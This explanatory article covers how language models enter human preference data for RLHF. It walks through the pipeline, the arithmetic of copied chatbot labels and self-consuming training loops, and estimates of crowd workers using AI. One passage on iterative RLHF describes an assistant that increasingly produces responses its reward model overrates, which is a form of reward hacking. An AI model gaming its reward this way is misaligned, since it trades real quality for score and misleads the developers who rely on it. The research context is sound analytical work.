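# AI-assisted and AI-simulated judgments in human preference data

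## How preference data are made and where AI can enter

Preference data are records of which of two or more responses to a prompt a person judged better, or of how highly the person rated each one. Companies use them to train assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text, and with only that training it tends to repeat the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of correcting this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) outlines the process in four steps. First, people known as raters, annotators or labelers rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a second model, the reward model, learns to score any output as those people would. Fourth, the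 developer trains the first model to produce text that scores well.

Language models now take part in most of these steps. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that model-made text and labels are replacing or expanding many parts of the process, and that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest assistants is unknown. How much of the signal still comes from people depends on which steps use models, and this is easiest to see by following a single comparison.

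### One comparison from start to finish

For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of drafts, to teach AI agents what people consider private. In one example, an aid worker asks an AI agent to email a logistics officer at the UN refugee agency in Kenya with a list of the households in one block that need priority food rations, including their family sizes and registration numbers. The first draft gives only that information, while the second adds medical notes on each household, such as the arm measurements of malnourished children and the swollen legs of a nursing mother. A rater on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, marked the second draft as leaking sensitive information and preferred the first "because it only shares operational data".

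Three openly available language models generated the scenarios, including the aid worker's request. For each scenario, the researchers drew a first name at random from US baby-name records, and a model then invented a profile, a story, an instruction, and the emails and database entries that the agent would find. All three models tended to write medical stories, so the researchers capped any one subject at a quarter of the dataset. Four years earlier, people had written the prompts for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most prompts from what OpenAI's customers had typed into a test interface, and had raters write the earliest ones. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information from OpenAI on how it selected prompts for GPT-4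 and its successors.

Both projects deliberately used models to write the candidate responses. Lambert explains that preference data work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model family has its own writing style. In the ration example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the discreet draft and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super wrote the leaking one. Models also chose which pairs people would see. A pair was kept only if three judge models all found that both drafts were sensible and at least one leaked, and mostly agreed that one draft was better.

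The rater then read the story, the instruction and the two drafts, marked whether each draft leaked something or left out something the task needed, chose the better one and explained the choice. An AI-written comparison listing which facts each draft contained appeared only after the rater had submitted these answers, and the rater could then revise them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and who worked without such help. They ranked between four and nine responses at a time and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

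Quality control came last. In *PrivacyAlign*, a language model read every explanation and flagged the vague ones. The researchers then reviewed raters with many flags by hand and deleted all the work of those they confirmed as poor. In *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, raters could go on to live work only if they agreed closely enough with labels from human experts. Agreement between raters was 78.1% for the preferred draft in *PrivacyAlign* and 72.6% among the contractors for InstructGPT, so an unusual label is weak evidence that a rater was careless or used a chatbot.

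### From choices to scores

A reward model turns these choices into numbers by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each response a score *r* and ties the chance of one response beating another to the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as.

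Ranking several responses produces many pairwise comparisons at once. One of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors could supply 36 comparisons by ranking nine responses, and if the contractor consulted a chatbot for that ranking, the chatbot would have influenced all 36.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the assistant's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. For each pair, training lowers this quantity:

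$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A response's score is β multiplied by how much more likely the response has become since training began. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

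Neither equation has a term for where a choice came from. A label that a rater copied from a chatbot counts as much in training as one the rater thought over for ten minutes, and a dataset of mixed origin yields one blended set of scores. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard methods also treat a three-to-two vote exactly like a five-to-nothing vote. Under Bradley-Terry, five separate votes split three to two imply a score gap of only about 0.4. If the developer reduces them to a single win, the data no longer limit the gap to that size.

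### Six entry points

A model can affect preference data at six places.

- Demonstration text: a contractor whose job is to write an ideal answer, for the assistant to imitate before any comparisons begin, pastes the prompt into a chatbot and hands in the reply.
- The label: a rater who cannot decide between two explanations of a tax rule asks a chatbot and clicks on the one it picks.
- The rater's standards: after a year of daily chatbot use, a rater marks down any answer that lacks headings and bullet points.
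- The candidates: in an illustration by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a user writes of struggling with a loss, and if the model offers only secular comfort, no rater can choose the religious kind.
- Quality control: in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), two reward models select preference pairs at scale with no further human supervision.
- Full replacement: Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had GPT-4o play the part of each of 530 participants in an experiment and judge the responses in their place.

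Model-written prompts, as in the ration example, belong with the candidates, since both fix what a rater gets to judge.

Some of this AI use is sanctioned and some is hidden. Developers who replace raters with a model usually do so to save money, and they can report it. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Raters paid by the item also have a financial motive to consult a chatbot against the rules, but their records look like everyone else's. Developers can discount sanctioned AI labels or keep them separate, but they have to find the hidden ones before they can do either.

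Using AI to help express a judgment also differs from using it to make one. A rater who chooses a draft and then asks a chatbot to tidy the grammar of the explanation has still made the choice, unlike a rater who pastes in both drafts and asks which is better. In practice, the two uses are harder to separate. Tamber and colleagues designed their AI comparison to list facts without making a judgment, and showed it only after the rater had committed to an answer. This protects the first judgment well, but a list of differences steers attention and may influence the revised label. Even polishing can matter in their project, because the judge model that later scores new drafts uses the raters' written explanations along with their choices, and rewording an explanation can change which reason the model takes from it.

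### What counts as human signal

Operationally, human signal is the part of the labels that would change if people's preferences changed while the models stayed the same. Suppose people came to see medical notes as useful to a logistics officer. A rater who reads the two drafts and decides would now pick the one with the notes, but a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict would still pick the plain one. GPT-4o playing the rater would also still pick the plain one, unless someone rewrote the description of the rater it was given.

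Before the change of heart, all three labels were identical. A high rate of agreement between a model and people therefore shows only that their labels match for now on the items tested, not whether the model's labels depend on people's judgments. Similarly, AI use can be common yet change few labels. If a chatbot would agree with a rater on nine items in ten, a rater who copies it every time changes only one label in ten, but none of the ten labels depends any longer on what the rater thinks.

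The definition gives less obvious results at the other entry points. If every candidate response offers secular comfort, raters may judge independently, but their labels will still not show a growing wish for religious comfort. A filter can also remove human signal if it discards choices that reflect this wish because they disagree with a model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* partly guards against this because one of its two selecting models learned only from labels that people had verified, so a new round of verification would pass on a change in taste. A rater whose standards come from chatbots still counts as a full source of human signal, since the definition includes preferences regardless of how people formed them. The labels alone cannot show whether chatbots shaped those preferences.

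All-human datasets are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion, or made one up on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In the paper's analysis of existing data, removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If preferences changed, a label that a bored rater picked at random would not reflect the change any better than a copied one. It therefore makes sense to compare AI-influenced labels with the noisy labels people actually produce.

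It also matters whose preferences are supposed to count. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Their raters followed detailed written instructions, so a shift in public taste would have affected the labels only as far as the instructions allowed.

### Taste, values and checkable answers

Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has a correct answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two assistants wrote competent poems, and no fact determines which is better. Many requests mix the two kinds. If the user also wants every sentence to begin with the letter g, a few lines of code can check that part and produce the preference label automatically, but which poem is more charming is still a matter of taste.

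When a question has a checkable answer, the rater's job is to find it. If a chatbot supplies the right answer, the label is as good as before, and if it supplies a wrong one, an expert can catch the error. But on questions of taste, the developer wants to measure the rater's own reaction, and a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict doesn't provide it, however sensible the verdict is.

The usual checks are also much weaker there. Coyne argues that comparison with reference answers suits projects in which raters stand in for the designers, and that agreement between raters is a fair test where they report on facts. Neither is a fair test where raters represent the varied views of a population, because such raters ought to disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise describes quality control for preference labels as fundamentally different from that for conventional annotation. Agreement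 checks can even favour raters who copy their answers from a chatbot, since two raters who copy the same one will agree almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, and their method gives more weight to raters who fit the consensus. With enough copiers in the pool, the method would rate them as more reliable than the other raters.

Questions of value are harder to check than they look. Tamber and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through the labelling script of CIMemories, a privacy benchmark that relies on model-made labels. For a performance review in which an employee had to explain changes in productivity, the model labelled it necessary to share that the employee had missed no days "since becoming sober". They object that telling an employer about a recovery from addiction carries risks that a thoughtful person would weigh. No reference answer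 exists to prove them right. They argue that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is. If so, the accuracy of a model's label can only be measured against people's judgments.

How much is lost when a model supplies such a label depends on why the developer asked people. According to Coyne, raters may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or hold some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public. A model can adequately replace raters in the first role if it reproduces the designers' views as faithfully as a contractor would. It cannot replace them in the third, even if it always picks the response they would, because their authority depends on who makes the choice.

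## The mathematics of mixing human and model judgments

When raters copy labels from a chatbot, the recorded preference moves towards the chatbot's taste, and the record also responds less to what people think. One short formula gives the size of both effects. Suppose raters compare explanations of a tax rule, where response A is short and plain and response B is long, with headings and bullet points. Raters who decide for themselves choose A with probability *h*, a chatbot chooses A with probability *m*, and a share *e* of the labels comes from the chatbot. The share of labels that favour A is then

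$$P(A) = (1-e)\,h + e\,m = h - e\,(h-m)$$

### Copied labels

Suppose people pick the plain answer 70% of the time (*h* = 0.70) and the chatbot picks it 5% of the time (*m* = 0.05). If 1% of labels come from the chatbot, the observed rate falls from 0.70 to 0.6935. At 10% it falls to 0.635. The majority flips once the chatbot's share of labels, *e*, passes (*h* − 0.5)/(*h* − *m*), which is 0.2/0.65, or about 0.31. A dataset can therefore show the opposite of what people prefer even when people supplied more than two thirds of its labels.

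The shift equals *e* multiplied by *h* − *m*, so it is zero if the chatbot's preferences match people's. The loss of human signal depends only on *e*. If support for plain answers fell by ten points among people, a dataset with *e* at 0.10 would show a fall of nine points, whatever the chatbot prefers.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the natural logarithm of P(A)/(1 − P(A)). The table gives the observed rate for three chatbots, with the score gap in parentheses.

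| Share from chatbot (*e*) | Chatbot prefers B (*m* = 0.05) | Chatbot picks at random (*m* = 0.5) | Chatbot strongly prefers A (*m* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 (0.85) | 0.700 (0.85) | 0.700 (0.85) |
| 0.01 | 0.694 (0.82) | 0.698 (0.84) | 0.703 (0.86) |
| 0.10 | 0.635 (0.55) | 0.680 (0.75) | 0.725 (0.97) |
| 0.31 | 0.499 (−0.01) | 0.638 (0.57) | 0.778 (1.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.375 (−0.51) | 0.600 (0.41) | 0.825 (1.55) |

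If 10% of labels come from a chatbot that prefers B, the gap shrinks by about a third. It shrinks more when people's preferences are nearly unanimous. If 95% of people prefer A, the same 10% share cuts the gap from 2.94 to 1.82, because labels for B rise from 5% to 14% and the large gap depended on those labels being rare. A chatbot that shares the majority's preference also distorts the data. At *e* = 0.31, it reduces a 30% minority to 22%, even though every copied label looks reasonable.

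The formula holds only if copying is unrelated to what the rater would have chosen. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call such copying a naive strategy, in which a worker gives an honest judgment with some probability and otherwise gives noise or a model's answer. They consider this more natural and common on crowdsourcing platforms than forming a judgment and then combining it with the model's. But raters may well consult a chatbot more often when they lean toward one answer. If 10% of labels come from the chatbot and all the copiers would have chosen A, the observed rate is 0.605. If they would all have chosen B, it is 0.705, and the copying has barely changed the result.

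Nobody can infer the population's true split from the observed rate alone. A rate of 0.635 fits a population that splits 63.5 to 36.5 with no copying, the worked example with 10% copying, or a population that splits 65 to 35 with 10% random labels. A similar problem arises when the raters are all human but differ in taste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning theory, cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of rater types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

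### Random and one-sided errors

When *m* is 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 + (1 − *e*)(*h* − 0.5). Random labels move the rate towards one half but never past it, so the majority stays the same unless every label is random.

Trained reward models show the same pattern. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomised some or all of the training labels and scored the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where chance accuracy is 50%. The models scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all of them random. Accuracy remained well above chance with half the labels random because ranking a pair requires only the sign of the gap between the two responses' scores. Accuracy fell most on reasoning questions and difficult chat questions.

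Larger datasets also average out random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, about the same share as if coin flips had replaced two thirds of the labels in a perfect dataset. The predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, though the theory predicts it for noisy labels only at larger numbers of comparisons.

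More data does not reduce a one-sided error. At *e* = 0.10, the bias in the worked example is 6.5 percentage points, which exceeds the usual margin of error (two standard errors) once there are about 200 comparisons of plain with formatted answers. At *e* = 0.01, the bias is 0.65 points, and it takes about 20,000 comparisons to exceed the margin. A small study can therefore ignore contamination of 1%, but a company with hundreds of thousands of comparisons may train a model on the bias as if it were a real but slight preference.

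Random errors still affect training, because the assistant learns from the size of the gaps as well as their direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes that noisy raters see every gap as smaller than it is. If they see each gap at half its size, their accuracy on a pair they would have labelled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. In a small simulated world, the paper's method for repairing a faulty reward function handled slightly noisier labels but did worse when the perceived gaps were halved.

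Coin flips shrink reward gaps less evenly. Replacing 37.5% of labels with coin flips also lowers a pair with 90% agreement to 75%, which halves its reward gap, but it lowers a pair with 60% agreement to about 56%, which removes only 38% of the gap. Strong preferences then look more like weak ones, so the reward model underestimates how much worse a very bad answer is.

### Suggestions

The same arithmetic applies to anchoring, the influence of a suggestion that a rater sees before deciding. Here *e* is the chance that a rater adopts the suggestion and *m* is the chance that the suggestion is A. If one rater in five adopts the suggestion, a tool that always suggests B lowers support for A from 0.70 to 0.56, and a tool that always suggests A raises it from 0.70 to 0.76. The difference between the two results, 0.20, equals *e*. An experimenter can therefore measure *e* by suggesting A to half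 the raters and B to the other half, without knowing what people would have chosen unaided.

The rate of agreement with a suggestion is a poor substitute for this measurement. Of the raters who see A suggested, 76% choose it, but 70% would have chosen it without the suggestion. The formula also treats adoption as all or nothing. If raters reject poor suggestions more often than good ones, *e* differs from item to item, and an average over easy items is not a reliable estimate for hard ones.

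### How many raters a crowd is worth

At Lambert's prices, a developer can buy 1,000 model labels for the cost of ten human ones. Whether the 1,000 contain more information depends on how similar their errors are.

If *n* judgments are equally noisy, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

For independent judgments *r* is zero and the bracket disappears. Setting the expression equal to the variance of an average of independent judgments gives the effective number of raters:

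$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With 1,000 simulated raters and a correlation of *r* = 0.1 between their judgments, the effective number of independent judgments is 9.9. Ten thousand raters would still count as fewer than 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*. On an evenly split question, a researcher who treated the 1,000 judgments as independent would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the true margin is about 32.

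Correlations between real models can be much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine model judges on 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

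The formula uses a single correlation for every pair. The mean correlation is enough for a plain average of equally noisy judgments, but a weighted vote requires more detail. The correlation must also be between raters' errors on the same question. Counting agreement as redundancy when raters all prefer the better of two answers would understate how informative they are. Human errors are also correlated, though less strongly. At *r* = 0.01, 1,000 people are worth about 91 independent raters, so a fair comparison for a simulated panel uses 91 rather than 1,000.

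The effective number also doesn't measure bias. If simulated raters choose A 5% of the time and people choose it 70% of the time, even a million independent simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

Correlation also limits how far random errors average out. Suppose a chatbot has no preference on a pair but gives the same arbitrary answer to everyone who asks. If one label in ten is a copy of that answer, the correlation between raters is about 0.01. Five raters then provide as much information as 4.8 independent raters, but a thousand provide only as much as about 80. The shared error averages out only across many pairs, however many raters label each one.

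### Repeated rounds of selection

So far the responses have stayed the same while the labels changed. Developers also train a model on the responses a judge selected, then use the new model to write the next set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when this process repeats in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example was the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and the enlarged pictures went into a dataset that others can train on.

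In their analysis, a model produces *K* candidates, and a judge picks one by an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to *K* options. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of picks exactly, and the cycle repeats. When *K* is very large, each round multiplies the probability of a response *x* with score *r*(*x*) by a simple factor:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}$$

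Responses that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer. Suppose the first model writes plain and formatted tax explanations equally often, and judges see two at a time and prefer the plain one 70% of the time. After one round 60% of answers are plain, after five rounds 90% are, and after ten rounds 99% are. The preferred style remains the more common one, but its share rises well above 70%, and users who prefer formatted answers end up with almost nothing they like.

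Ferbach and colleagues proved this in general. The average of *e^r* rises each round by an amount proportional to its variance, until it reaches its maximum and the variance vanishes. Only the top-scoring responses remain, in their original proportions, so selection can preserve variety among equally good responses but cannot add a good response that the first model never produced.

The researchers also tested the loop on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When the score was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely, the class proportions still diverged, even though no class was explicitly targeted, because the classifier was surer about some classes than others. So a judge's incidental habits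 can change the output as effectively as its intended preferences.

### Mixed judges in the loop

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) applies the mixture formula to this loop, with some choices made by users and the rest by a judge with other preferences. The paper considers malicious users, but its theorem applies to any second judge, including a chatbot. The users' average value of *e^r* is guaranteed to keep rising if the two judges' values are positively correlated across the model's outputs, but not if they are negatively correlated.

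In the tax example, where the two judges disagree, plain answers eventually take over completely if the chatbot's share, *e*, is below 0.31, and formatted answers do if it is above. Changing *e* from 0.30 to 0.32 moves the labels by 1.3 percentage points in a single round, but over many rounds it can switch the output from all plain answers to all formatted ones. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved more generally that if some responses score just below the best, an arbitrarily small error in the scores can replace the final distribution with one that doesn't overlap it.

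Disagreement can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model each choice as following one set of preferences with probability *q* and a different set otherwise. If the judge sees many candidates and each set scores the other's favourites much lower than its own, both sets' favourites survive, in shares close to *q* and 1 − *q*. When *q* is 0.7 and each set scores the other's favourites two points lower, the first set's favourites end up as between about 65% and 81% of the output.

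The result depends heavily on how many candidates each person is shown. Suppose 70% of people always want plain answers and 30% always want formatted ones. If they see two answers at a time, they produce the same labels as a population in which each person picks the plain answer over the formatted one 70% of the time, and formatted answers disappear as before. With ten candidates, nearly everyone sees an answer of the kind they want, and the share of plain answers settles at 71%. It settles at 88% with four candidates and reaches 100% with three. In this simple case, a minority keeps its kind of answer only if its share of the population multiplied by the number of candidates exceeds one. Preference data usually come from pairs, which are the least favourable case for a minority.

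In Falahati and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, mixing two preferences with unequal weights left almost no variety. Their measure of variety across the ten classes, which has a maximum of 2.30, ended at 1.10 when the two preferences had equal weight. At 70 to 30 it ended at 0.04, about the same as with a single preference. Five equally weighted preferences gave 1.69.

Variety also depends on whether judges take turns or filter each other's selections. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied a developer who selects outputs before the public does. A response has to pass both filters, so if the developer and the public share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the developer's favourites survive and the public chooses among them. A model that screens responses before human raters see them would play the developer's role. The theorem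 behind these results assumes fixed preferences and a dataset that fills up with selected model outputs, so it describes an extreme case.

### Data from outside the loop

In Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, variety disappears even if people make every choice, so adding human judges does not prevent it. As a remedy, they studied adding responses from outside the loop in every round, such as human-written text, real photographs or outputs saved from the first model. They showed that the average of *e^r* still ends up higher than at the start. The output also stays within a fixed distance of the outside data if those data make up more than (*K* − 1)/*K* of the training set. This threshold is one half when judges compare two candidates and three quarters when they compare four.

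Above the same threshold, Zhao and colleagues proved that the loop settles on the same distribution wherever it starts, and that small scoring errors have small effects. If judges compare two candidates, three quarters of the data come from outside, and the scores are wrong by at most 0.2, no category's share of the output moves by more than 5 percentage points. It is not known whether the loop settles below the threshold. Outside data offer less protection when the second judge's scores oppose the users'. Wei and Zhang found that in this case, adding real data does not by itself guarantee any improvement for users.

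These results treat people's preferences as fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, a response with a large enough early advantage comes to dominate the model's output, and people come to prefer it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 simulation, a model whose simulated users initially preferred airplanes produced more than 95% airplanes by round 20, while one whose users initially preferred cats moved towards cats. When 90% of each training batch came from the original pictures, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

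The proof requires far more outside data than the simulation needed. Even if users choose with ordinary Bradley-Terry sharpness, its worst-case constants mean that more than 99.7% of the training data must come from outside, and the simulated users chose much more sharply. The choice of outside data also matters. Wei and colleagues oversampled four classes at risk of disappearing and kept each above 8% of the output with only a third of the data from outside. An even sample failed to do this when half the data came from outside.

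Fresh labels on the model's own outputs are a weaker safeguard. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied the effect of repeatedly retraining the reward model on new judgments of the assistant's latest responses. Because the assistant is trained to score highly, it increasingly produces responses that the reward model overrates, and these then dominate the next round of training data. In small-scale tests, the errors were especially likely to grow when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, even though the labels were correct. They prevented this by penalising the assistant for outputs that would push the next reward model towards overrating them. They also tried this method on a language model with about a billion parameters.

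## How often online workers use AI

The damage from copied labels depends on *e*, the share of labels that come from a chatbot, and raters who copy against the rules have good reason to hide it. The best evidence comes from Prolific and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a similar website where people earn small sums for short tasks. Estimates of AI use on them range from 1% to more than 80%, partly because some researchers count the workers who have ever used AI, others count the answers to a single task, and others count everything a group of people did over several years.

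### Early estimates from a summarising task

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. Using one was tempting because summarising a dense abstract is laborious, and a chatbot can do it in seconds from the pasted instructions. They took the task from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people retell it, for which machine-written summaries would have been useless.

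General-purpose AI detectors did badly on these texts. The popular detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on summaries that people had written for the 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. It correctly labelled 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. The estimate is a range because it depends on the probability required to count a summary as synthetic. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, and 15 of them at least a 98% chance.

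Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, it labelled ten as synthetic. But five typed summaries are a weak test for false alarms, and with only 46 summaries in all, the confidence intervals range from 20% to 61%.

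A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to more than 160 workers on Prolific and estimated that 33% to 35% had used a model. They then randomly assigned another 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three wordings of the request with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot. The table gives the estimated share of model-written summaries for each version.

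| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT or other AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use cut AI use by almost half. Asking them afterwards whether they had used it was unreliable. Of the 31 workers who met strict criteria for ChatGPT use, such as finishing impossibly fast or leaving in stray text from its web page, only 11 admitted it. Quality checks would not have exposed them either, because the summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of each abstract's key terms than the others did (40% against 31%). The flagged summaries were also much more similar to one another.

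### The linked chat histories

These estimates infer AI use from its traces in one task. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what workers typed into ChatGPT. For an unrelated project, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. Months later, the researchers invited them to share their Prolific records, without mentioning the chats, and 425 agreed. The usable records cover 408 workers and their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Each submission is one worker's attempt at one study.

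For each submission, the researchers looked for ChatGPT messages that the worker had sent between starting and finishing. They found some in 12,564 submissions (1.76%). GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, then read those chats and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied material that could answer any part of the study, not counting grammar corrections to answers the worker had already written. By this test, ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions (1.00%, confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author checked 100 of the submissions with messages by hand and agreed with the model on 88. The model can't have missed many cases, since the rate would be 1.76% even if every chat it read had supplied an answer.

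Over three years, 68.4% of these workers used ChatGPT on at least one study. This is compatible with the 1% because the average worker made about 1,750 submissions. Only 13.5% used it on at least 2% of their submissions.

The 5% of workers who used AI most (21 people) made 64.1% of the AI-assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of AI use falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. These figures imply that the 21 made about 12% of all submissions and together used ChatGPT on roughly one in 18 of their own.

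The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers not selected for AI use. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which estimates how common a behavior is without revealing who did it. Each person saw short lists of statements, for example about having abandoned a study in the past month, and reported only how many were true. One of the lists also contained a statement about having used AI on a Prolific study. If adding that statement raises the average count by 0.14, it must be true of about 14% of people. The estimate was 14.2%, too close to the direct answer to show that anonymity made people more candid.

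Both figures are probably far too low. About 63% of the survey's population use ChatGPT weekly, and if those people resemble the donors, at least 43% of all workers have used AI on a study. Some respondents may have forgotten using AI once years ago, or may not have thought that asking a chatbot one question counted as help. Self-reports also leave out how often people use AI. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This figure has often been cited as evidence of contamination, but it is the share of people who reported using AI, not the share of answers that involved it.

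In the assisted submissions, ChatGPT usually supplied only part of the work. In 40% of them, the worker sent it a single message. In the others, a median of 29% of the study passed between the first message and the last. ChatGPT therefore probably supplied well below 1% of all individual answers.

Workers had help with a bounded answer, such as a multiple-choice option or a rating, in 52.6% of the assisted submissions and with free text in 57.5%; some submissions involved both. In 55.1%, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective question about the worker's own experiences, attitudes, preferences or evaluations. A choice between two assistants' responses would fall into this group. Workers asked for help with knowledge and reasoning in 52.2%.

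Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they decided on, compared with 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the chat contained the study's instruction not to use AI, and the researchers paid for all of them. The AI policy is unknown for most studies, so nobody can say how much of the 1% broke a rule.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Sehgal and colleagues did not collect histories from chatbots other than ChatGPT. Of the 408 workers, 76.5% used at least one other chatbot more than once a month. If the workers relied on those chatbots for studies as much as on ChatGPT, the true rate would be nearer 2%. However, the sample also pushes the estimate up, because it leaves out the roughly one-third of Prolific workers who use ChatGPT less than weekly.

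Neither correction brings the figure close to the 30% from 2023. The linked records cover more than three years, including the summer of 2023, and show no detectable rise or fall, so the difference probably comes from the task. Summarizing a medical abstract is an unusual task on a platform where many studies ask people to click answers to opinion questions, and researchers chose it because they expected workers to use AI for it.

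### Prolific and Mechanical Turk compared

The choice of platform makes an even larger difference. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with the same entry requirements. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (83.7%) on Mechanical Turk.

They flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. Copying or pasting alone is too common to prove AI use, since 30.7% of their participants did one or the other at least once. A 45% figure from a Prolific pilot in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) has the same problem, because it counts everyone who tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

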